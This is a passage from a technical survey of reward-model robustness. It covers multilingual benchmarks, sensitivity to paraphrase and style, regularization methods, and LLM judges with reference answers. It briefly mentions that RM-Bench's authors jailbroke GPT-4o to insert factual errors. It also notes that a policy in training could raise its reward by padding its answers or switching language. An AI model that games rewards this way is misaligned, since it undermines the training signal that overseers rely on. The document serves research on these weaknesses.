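Translation changes a text more than paraphrasing does, but the better answer should still be better. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) created *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 22 other languages with Google Translate, having people check the results, and removing prompts that had translated badly. They tested 25 reward models. Generative models scored an average of 3% lower than in English, while scalar models and implicit reward models from DPO scored more than 8% lower.

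Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Some individual models varied much more:

| Reward model | Type | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Scalar | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B | Implicit (DPO) | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

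Poor translation accounts for some of the loss, since switching from a weaker system to Google Translate raised accuracy by 1% to 3%. But native speakers who judged samples in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the final labels 94% to 98% of the time, so translation had rarely changed which answer was better. Reward models did better in languages with more available training text, as one would expect if their grasp of a language depends on how much of it they were trained on. The average drop for the ten best models was smallest on reasoning questions, at about 2%, compared with about 6% on ordinary chat.

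The languages in M-RewardBench are not an especially hard selection, since none of them counts as low-resource. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, adds Bengali and Kazakh for that reason. *mR3* (2025) still described reward models as worse outside English, although it based this on Gureja and colleagues' results and one other paper.

A reward model can also rank answers correctly within every language and still score some languages higher than others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave the same questions and answers in 23 languages to four scalar reward models and four prompted LLM judges. Accuracy was often above 90%, but the scalar models gave higher scores to texts in languages that were less common on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic texts got some of the highest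 scores, and English, French and Italian texts some of the lowest.

One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. The Skywork 8B model ranked them correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A safety filter with a single cutoff between those scores would block the English version and let the Ukrainian one through. With the cutoff at the median score, 23% of English answers to the safety questions passed, compared with 67% of Ukrainian answers.

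Zhou and colleagues found that scores rose with the underlying language model's uncertainty about a text. But a text's language still predicted its score after they controlled for this, so uncertainty is at most part of the explanation. Uneven translation quality may also have contributed, since Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, which doesn't match Gureja and colleagues' own account.

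A shift in score that affects every answer to a prompt equally does no harm, because reinforcement learning favors whichever answer scores higher. A shift would matter if the policy could get a higher score by answering in a different language. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a policy to test it, and in their main experiments they translated the prompt and the answer together.

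### Measuring lost confidence

Counting flips misses cases where the ranking holds but the gap between the scores shrinks. If the Bradley–Terry probability for the better answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the ranking is the same, but the reward model now distinguishes the answers much less clearly. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, a paper first released in December 2025, measured these changes. For each pair they subtracted the probability after an edit from the probability before it, then calculated

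$$\hat e = \frac{\text{average fall in probability}}{\text{standard deviation of the falls}}$$

To test whether the result could be due to chance, they randomly reversed the signs of the individual score changes many times and checked how often this produced a result as large as the real one.

They applied ten kinds of edit to the chat questions in another benchmark, RM-Bench, and tested 26 reward models. Extra spaces around the prompt's punctuation caused a statistically significant loss of confidence in only three models. Replacing words in the answers with synonyms caused one in 20 models, and translating the answers caused one in 22. The synonym effects were mostly modest, typically between 0.2 and 0.45 standard deviations. Reward models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

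Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely more on matching words than on meaning. The results fit this explanation, but the paper describes the edits inconsistently. It first calls them changes of style that keep the meaning, but later says that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core" of an answer. If a synonym was a poor fit, some loss of confidence by the reward model was justified.

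A model that passes one such test may not pass another. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar model was one of only four with no significant loss under any of the ten edits, but in Wu and colleagues' tests it lost 15 points of accuracy on paraphrases and 17 on typos made by hitting a neighboring key.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether these weaknesses affect training. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and trained two policies with each, one on ordinary text and one on prompts and answers with the same kinds of edits. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The higher a reward model's risk score, the worse the policy trained on edited text did against the one trained on ordinary text, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably made the correlation stronger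 than it would be across all 26. The comparison also doesn't show that reward models with lower risk scores produce better policies when the training text is clean.

### Penalizing differences between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues' remedy was to train a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, so their reward model learned from ratings instead of preference pairs. Llama 3 70B paraphrased each answer, and training minimized the average of

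$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the answer's rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, normally 10. Suppose an answer rated 3 scores 3.4 and its paraphrase scores 2.4. The first term is 0.16 and the penalty is 10, so training mainly pushes the model to close the gap between the two scores. A model that gave every text the same score would avoid the penalty, but its first term would be large.

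For comparison, the researchers trained an augmented model that treated each paraphrase as another answer with the same rating. The second term of its loss was $(r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2$, or 0.36 in this example. The results below are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, first for the original pairs and then for the reworded ones, with drops in percentage points.

| Category | Measure | Standard | Augmented | Regularized |
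|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Original → reworded | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| | Drop on paraphrases | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| | Drop on other edits | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Hard chat | Original → reworded | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| | Drop on paraphrases | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| | Drop on other edits | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Original → reworded | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
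| | Drop on paraphrases | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| | Drop on other edits | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Original → reworded | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |
| | Drop on paraphrases | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| | Drop on other edits | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

The regularized model, trained with the penalty, had the smallest overall drop in every category. The benefit extended to types of edits it hadn't been trained on, which accounted for nearly all of the benefit on hard chat. But the drop was smaller partly because the model scored lower on the original pairs. In ordinary chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better results on reworded pairs and 3.1 from worse results on the originals. On safety, the regularized model did worse than the standard one on both original and reworded pairs. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting inflates accuracy on the original benchmark,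 which would make the lower accuracy on the originals less worrying. That argument doesn't apply to the loss on reworded safety pairs, which they attribute to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

The regularized model was also better at selecting answers. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers per prompt, and also trained policies on the answers it picked. Llama 3 70B, used as the judge, preferred the regularized model's results up to 59% of the time, and 52% to 58% of the time when the answers compared were nearly equal in length. However, Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases, and no people checked its judgments.

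### Teaching the difference between content and style

The penalty works less well when the paraphrases change the meaning of the original answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that rewriting an answer can change its content by accident, and that paraphrases don't cover the range of styles a reward model will meet. Their method, Crome, from Google DeepMind and academic partners, adds two kinds of training pair.

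For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, which produces a pair with a known winner. The second kind takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither is now any use, so the pair counts as a tie, with the loss

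$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If the reward model gives the longer answer extra points whatever the question, these pairs penalize it. Singhal and colleagues had used mismatched questions in a similar way to reduce the effect of length, but Crome's developers don't have to know in advance which shortcuts to look for.

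The best version of Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for a standard reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds mismatched answers. So in this experiment greater robustness did not reduce accuracy on the original pairs. Wu and colleagues had not released their reworded benchmark, but they helped Srivastava and colleagues rebuild it. On the rebuilt version, Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of edit. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on the reworded pairs than on the originals, a slightly smaller drop than RRM's 21.5%.

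## Whether scores change when the meaning or the question changes

A reward model that scored answers only by topic would give the same score to every paraphrase of an answer. It would also give the same score to "reheating does not destroy the toxins" and "reheating destroys the toxins". Paraphrase tests alone would not reveal this flaw, so researchers also make a small edit that changes an answer's meaning, or keep the answer and change the question, and then check whether the score changes.

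### Summaries with the roles swapped

Early results were encouraging. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to judge short summaries of Reddit posts. They then tested the models on pairs in which one text should clearly score higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which that text did.

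| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| The post's title | The title of another post from the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| The post's title | The same title, written twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
| Summary by the post's author | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |

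Reversing the roles in a summary changes few of its words, so a model that only matched words against the post would struggle with the first row. The second row shows that the scores depended on the post as well as on the summary. Oddly, the smaller model usually gave the higher score to the summary with the stray question in the last row, even though those pairs come from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model made this mistake less often but did much worse than the smaller one on titles written twice.

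Stiennon and colleagues also had people improve existing summaries with small edits. Other people, who didn't know which version was the edited one, preferred it 85.6% of the time, and the larger reward model did so 83.7% of the time. The averages hide a difference between two kinds of edit:

| Edit | People prefer it | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
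| Makes the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |

People also preferred the lengthening edits, by 12 points, but the gap was 23 points for both reward models. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one by the same amount on both kinds of edit, and it relied on length just as much.

Some edits changed a single word. When an editor corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", the score rose by 0.64, which is a 65% preference for the corrected version on the Bradley–Terry scale. Another editor corrected a summary that said the writer had lost a friend, when he had lost a phone, but the score fell by 0.64. Stiennon and colleagues chose these examples from edits that had changed the score a lot, so the examples don't show how much an edit typically changed the score.

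Conditions in this experiment favored the reward models, which started out as models trained to summarize the same kind of post and then learned from about 65,000 comparisons on that one task. The prompt also included the post, so a model could check each claim in a summary against it. A chatbot's reward model has to judge answers on any subject, usually with no source text to compare them with.

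### Similar questions with different answers

Suppose one user asks for the three primary colors in the subtractive color model, and another asks for those in the additive model. The answers are cyan, magenta and yellow for the first user, and red, green and blue for the second. The questions differ by only one word, but each answer is wrong for the other question.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs like this. They searched four datasets for prompts that were similar but not equivalent, using a model that turns sentences into vectors and keeping pairs whose similarity fell between 0.75 and 0.9. The datasets cover technical questions, translation, paraphrases of tweets and summaries of news stories. Call the prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their proper answers $y_A$ and $y_B$.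 The test has two measures:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \text{share of cases where } r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_A,y_B)$$

$$C_{\text{ins}} = \text{share of cases where } r(x_A,y_A) > r(x_B,y_A)$$

The first measure, response consistency, is how often the right answer to a question outscores the answer to the neighboring question. The second, instruction consistency, is how often an answer scores higher under its own question than under the neighboring one. A scorer that ignored the question would average 50% on the first measure, because it would favor the same answer under both questions and be right for only one.

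Reward models built on Llama 7B scored 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency. The human scores were 82.8% and 81.7%, based on votes by three of the paper's authors on 100 examples. The reward models scored 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from the same datasets. Both answers in an ordinary pair are attempts at the same question, so a model can often pick the preferred answer without checking that it fits the question.

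The result on instruction consistency is less serious than it looks, because that measure compares scores under two different prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss never does. A reward model could correctly rank every pair of answers to the same prompt and still fail it. Shen and colleagues therefore expected it to be the harder of the two measures. This explanation doesn't apply to the first measure, which matters more for training a policy.

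Even so, 53.6% is hard to reconcile with the earlier results on summaries. Response consistency on the news stories was only 47.7%, although the paper's example pairs a woman made homeless by a storm with a couple who feared they could never have a child. Telling those apart doesn't take a fine grasp of language, and Stiennon and colleagues' models almost never confused one post's title with another's. Shen and colleagues trained their models differently, though. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute, and they didn't start from a model that had already learned to summarize. Their near-chance scores may reflect those particular reward models as much as reward models in general.

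The team tried two general remedies, replacing words in the training answers with synonyms and averaging each score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together, these raised the two measures to 57.3% and 54.1%. Training directly on examples in the test's format raised the measures to 64.2% and 62.9%, while accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose by only a point, to 76.6%.

To test whether this affects the policy, Shen and colleagues trained two policies on technical questions, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model trained on the contrasting examples. Human raters judged answers to 500 questions. With the second reward model, usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, a statistically significant gain. Relevance stayed at about 92%, and factuality hardly changed, from 49.1% to 50.0%. On a separate benchmark where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, scores rose from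 3.44 to 3.89 on opening questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 on follow-ups.

The reward model that was better at matching answers to questions had little room to make answers more relevant, because the standard policy was already on topic nearly all the time. Shen and colleagues report that the standard policy's answers tended to become less useful as they went on, and that the second policy had less of this problem. The experiment compared one policy of each kind, and it can't separate the effect of greater consistency from other effects of the additional training examples.

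### One wrong word, in three styles

Contrast Instructions changes the question. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, kept the question and changed the answer, in two ways at once. One change altered what the answer said and the other altered only its style. Their example is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave these scores:

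| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Says the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" instead | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a remark on how paradoxical quantum mechanics is | No | 4.66 |

A score difference of 0.01 amounts to a 50.2% preference for the right answer, barely above chance. Adding an empty remark to the wrong answer raised the score nineteen times as much as using the right word did.

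The benchmark has more than 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so that reward models couldn't pick the right one just by recognizing the work of a stronger chatbot. For the general questions, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert a factual error, and people checked that the error was there. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and used known solutions or software tests to find a right one and a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in Markdown, with formatting such as headings and lists.

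Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three Hard ones.

The best model overall was an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork. It ranked 89.0% of the Easy pairs correctly, 74.7% of the Normal pairs and 46.6% of the Hard pairs. The 46.6% is this one model's score, although the paper's summary presents it as an average for state-of-the-art models. Among the top 20 models overall, accuracy on Hard pairs ranged from 33.1% to 69.4%.

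The Skywork model could score below 50% and still respond to whether an answer was right. Suppose the score gap between a right and a wrong answer in the same style follows a bell curve across pairs, and a more elaborate style adds a fixed bonus. The result on Normal pairs then implies an average gap of 0.67 standard deviations, and the result on Hard pairs implies a bonus of 0.75. Together they predict 92% on Easy pairs, fairly close to the 89.0% that Liu and colleagues observed. On this rough estimate, the model did respond to content, but extra length and formatting raised its scores slightly more than being right did.

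A model can also reach high accuracy on Hard pairs without a better grasp of content. SOLAR 10.7B got 69.4% on Hard pairs but only 57.5% on Easy pairs. It favored plain answers, which helps when the wrong answer is the elaborate one and hurts otherwise. Accuracy on Normal pairs measures grasp of content better, and SOLAR's 67.6% on those was below Skywork's.

Developers have tried to avoid the problem by having a reward model score correctness and wordiness separately, as Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron does. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the benchmark's answers and found that the correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on the safety questions. On mathematics and code, the right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

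On this test, implicit reward models from DPO beat scalar ones trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points, the reverse of what Nikulkov found on his data. They kept that lead only when their scores came from comparing the policy with the frozen copy it started from.

Reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.55 across tests of mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But the comparison used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

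### Scores from 2026

The 46.6% comes from a 2024 model, and not all newer reward models do better. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained standard scalar models on about 40,500 human preference pairs. The one built on Qwen3 8B got 34.8% on Hard pairs. Their own design mixes three scores, computed from the final token's vector, the average of all the answer's vectors and a weighted average of them, in proportions that depend on the prompt and the answer. This raised accuracy on Hard pairs to 43.0%. With a smaller base model, Phi-3.5 mini, the same design cut accuracy on Hard pairs from 34.7% to 21.1% even though the overall result improved, so it doesn't reliably correct for the effects of style.

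Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, a paper from September, attacked the style effect directly. They started with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on about 75,000 preference pairs, which got 42.4% on Hard pairs. They kept the same pairs but changed how much each one counted in training. To choose the weights, they estimated what would happen to the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs if a given training pair counted for more. For training pair $j$ the estimate is

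$$\chi_j = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\; \ell_j(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ is the model's parameters, which the researchers vary slightly around their trained values. $\phi$ is the loss on one group of RM-Bench pairs, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. If the variations that improve the model's fit to pair $j$ also tend to improve its results on Hard pairs, the covariance is positive and $\chi_j$ is negative, so giving pair $j$ more weight should lower the loss on Hard pairs.

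The researchers used these estimates for every training pair to solve for the weights that would raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the reward model from scratch. The table lists these results alongside the others.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
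|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron 340B (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, standard (2026) | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, AdaJudge (2026) | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

Neither 2026 paper used the strongest reward models available. According to Wang and colleagues, the most robust ones on this benchmark come from a team that selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, several hundred times as many as Wang and colleagues used. Still, the newer figures show that a recent base model and an ordinary preference dataset produce a reward model that tends to favor the more elaborate of two answers, even when that answer is wrong.

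Reweighting raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 14 points, but lowered it by 14 points on Easy pairs and 1.5 points on Normal pairs. The retrained model was therefore no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had mostly stopped rewarding elaborate style, which is useful because a policy in training could otherwise raise its score by padding its answers.

Most of the gain on Hard pairs came from two of the four subjects: general-knowledge chat, where accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, and mathematics, where it rose from 21.4% to 35.2%. Accuracy on code stayed at 29%. After reweighting, chat accuracy was almost the same on Easy pairs (65.5%) and Hard pairs (65.9%), so on average the style bonus was gone. But both were about nine points below the 74.3% for answers in matching styles. Style differences apparently still affected the scores, but no longer in a consistent direction.

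The reweighted model did worse on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. When the helpful answer was the more elaborate one, the model scored it above the refusal only 52.2% of the time, down from 96.3%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. A different target, set separately for each subject, gave a smaller gain on Hard pairs, to 52.6%, and slightly better overall accuracy than the original model.

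Some of the improvement may not carry over to other material, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% with the first target and to 73.1% with the second. The researchers had also consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

### Deleting the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that removing the question changed reward models' scores surprisingly little. Removing it should matter if a model scores an answer as a reply to the question. They tested four reward models for mathematics, which learned from solutions marked right or wrong, unlike the models discussed so far, which learned from human preferences. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured how much the scores moved after various changes to the input.

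Deleting the question affected the scores least. Replacing it with an unrelated question affected them more, and changing only the numbers in the original question affected them most, especially on a set of grade-school word problems. Removing steps from the solution generally affected the scores more than deleting the question did, especially when only the final answer remained.

They also used the reward models for best-of-n selection. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems when the reward model received the correct question, no question or the wrong question.

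| Policy and reward model | Policy alone | Proper question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B policy, 1.5B reward model, n = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B policy, 7B reward model, n = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B policy, 8B reward model that scores whole solutions, n = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B policy, 8B reward model that scores each step, n = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

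Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem it is supposed to solve. The first row is limited evidence for this, because the reward model had added only 2.1 points, of which deleting the question removed 0.4. The policy already solved most of the problems it could solve, so selection had little room to help. Selection had more room with the weaker Llama policy, where deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points the first reward model had added. Across the four rows, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of their benefit without seeing the question.

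That is still a large share, but solutions to mathematics problems tend to restate much of the question. A solution might begin, "Tom has 12 apples and gives away 5, so he has 12 − 5 = 7 left." A careful human grader could check that without seeing the problem, and would also do fairly well on the whole set without the questions. Best-of-n selection makes the question even less necessary, since all the candidates are attempts at the same problem and the reward model only has to find one without a mistake. The question is needed to catch a solution that misreads the problem but makes no other mistake.

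The results with the wrong question can also be explained without a fault in the reward model. Sixteen solutions to a problem about apples are all wrong answers to a question about trains. A perfect grader would fail them all and have no basis for choosing, so its pick would be no better than a random one. The Llama results, at or just below those of the policy alone, are roughly what such a grader would produce. A reward model that ignored the question would have done as well with the wrong question as with the right one.

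The response to altered numbers supports the same conclusion. If the problem now gives Tom 15 apples, the old solution is wrong and its score should change. Xu and colleagues take this sensitivity as evidence that the models check whether the numbers in the question and the solution are consistent. That may be so, but a model can't check the solution against the question without using the question. Their measure records only the size of the change in score, so it doesn't show whether the scores fell as they should have.

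One finding fits their view better. Swapping in an unrelated question moved the scores less than altering the numbers did, even though a solution to a different problem is at least as wrong as one with mismatched numbers. When the question and the solution had nothing in common, the models seem to have partly fallen back on scoring the solution by itself. That works tolerably well in mathematics, but it would be useless for the advice to throw the chicken out, which is right or wrong depending on the question.

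### Which parts of meaning the scores follow

The tests disagree less than their headlines do once style is out of the way. RM-Bench's Normal pairs match a right answer with a wrong one in the same style, so neither length nor formatting gives much help. Wang and colleagues' reward model, before any reweighting, ranked these shares of them correctly:

| Subject | What separates the two answers | Accuracy |
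|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | One refuses and the other complies | 98.6% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | One helps and the other refuses | 92.2% |
| General knowledge | One contains a factual error | 73.2% |
| Mathematics | One reaches the wrong result | 60.6% |
| Code | One fails its software tests | 52.2% |

A refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words, so a model needs to read little to do well on the top row. The second row is more informative because a model that always favors refusals can't do well on both harmful requests and harmless ones, which should be answered. It has to take some account of what the user asked, as Stiennon and colleagues' models did when they distinguished one post's title from another's.

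The models detected the reversed roles in those summaries far more often than they detected factual errors, even though the reversals were subtler than most such errors. In that test the prompt included the post, so the model could compare the summary with it. Recognizing that "entanglement" is wrong requires some knowledge of physics, and recognizing that a program fails requires working out what it does. reWordBench also found that comments reading "good" and "bad" in code could affect scores more than the program itself. The scores on code, at 52.2%, were close to random even when the answers did not differ in style.

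Miao and colleagues' results partly support blaming this on weak base models. Across all three difficulty levels, their standard reward model built on Qwen3 4B scored 67.6% on code, while the older Skywork model, with twice as many parameters, scored 54.5%. But the version built on Qwen3 8B, from the same family and with the same training data, scored only 59.5%.

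## Judging answers the judge could not have given

A reward model can interpret an answer correctly and still score it wrongly because it lacks the facts. On the chicken question, a better grasp of language would not help a model that hasn't learned that the toxins survive reheating.

Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a judge could itself answer 60% of the questions in a test, and picks the better of two answers 95% of the time on those questions and 55% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 55% = 79%, which looks respectable, although the judge is only slightly better than chance on 40% of the test. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the judge could not answer 70% of them, its accuracy would fall to 67%.

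The effect of that 55% on training depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. Random errors mostly cancel out over many answers, so training still moves the policy slightly toward correct answers. But if the judge has learned a falsehood, such as that thorough heating makes any meat safe, it will be wrong every time the question comes up, and training will teach the policy the same falsehood.

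### Finance questions with and without an answer key

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models judge answers to questions the models can and can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts in the first year. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found that 15 of those reference answers were wrong or badly reasoned, and rewrote them.

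Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer, and for the finance questions the markers were the professionals who had written those questions. An answer with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one of the two tasks, a judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The researchers measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa:

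$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With two options and no ties, a kappa of 0.30 means agreement on 65% of pairs, and 0.83 means about 92%.

Each judge worked with no reference answer, with its own answer, or with the expert's answer. The table gives kappa separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

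| Judge | Answered correctly: none / own / expert | Got wrong: none / own / expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had got wrong. Those questions may be harder in other ways too, such as having more convincing wrong answers. But giving GPT-4o the expert's answer raised its score from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same pairs. GPT-4o could therefore read both answers well enough to compare them with a third, but it had lacked the right answer. Writing its own answer first helped a judge only on questions it could already answer.

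The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall agreement with people was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with the expert's. Agreement fell to 0.21 when people had edited the expert's answer to make it wrong. The judges then tended to mark right answers as wrong, although in a few cases a judge spotted the error in the reference and did not follow it.

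Krumdick and colleagues also tested five of the top reward models from RewardBench. Some were no better at picking the right answer than simple formulas that count the words an answer shares with the expert's. The comparison favored the formulas, because they had the expert's answer and the reward models did not. The weakest LLM judge did better than any of the reward models when it was given the expert's answer.

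Agreement between LLM judges is a poor substitute for this kind of check, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four leading models used the official grading criteria to grade answers to 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. They ranked 23 models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared a language model's grades with those of human examiners on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and found that they differed substantially. In the social sciences, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues apply these terms to LLM judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), and complain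 that research has concentrated on reliability.

### Pairs that one model wrote

The finance pairs came from different models, so a judge could sometimes pick the right answer by recognizing the better model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) removed that clue by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and keeping the questions on which it produced both right and wrong answers. In each of the resulting 350 pairs, both answers came from the same model and had much the same style. Of these pairs, 154 test college-level knowledge, 98 are reasoning puzzles, 56 are mathematics problems and 42 are programming problems.

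An LLM judge compared each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that guessed at random would therefore score 25% if it guessed afresh each time, and 50% if it chose the same answer both times. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't matter and guessing gives 50%. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

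| Scorer | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (LLM judge) | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (LLM judge) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B (reward model) | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
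| Skywork Llama 8B (reward model) | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| GRM Gemma 2B (reward model) | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

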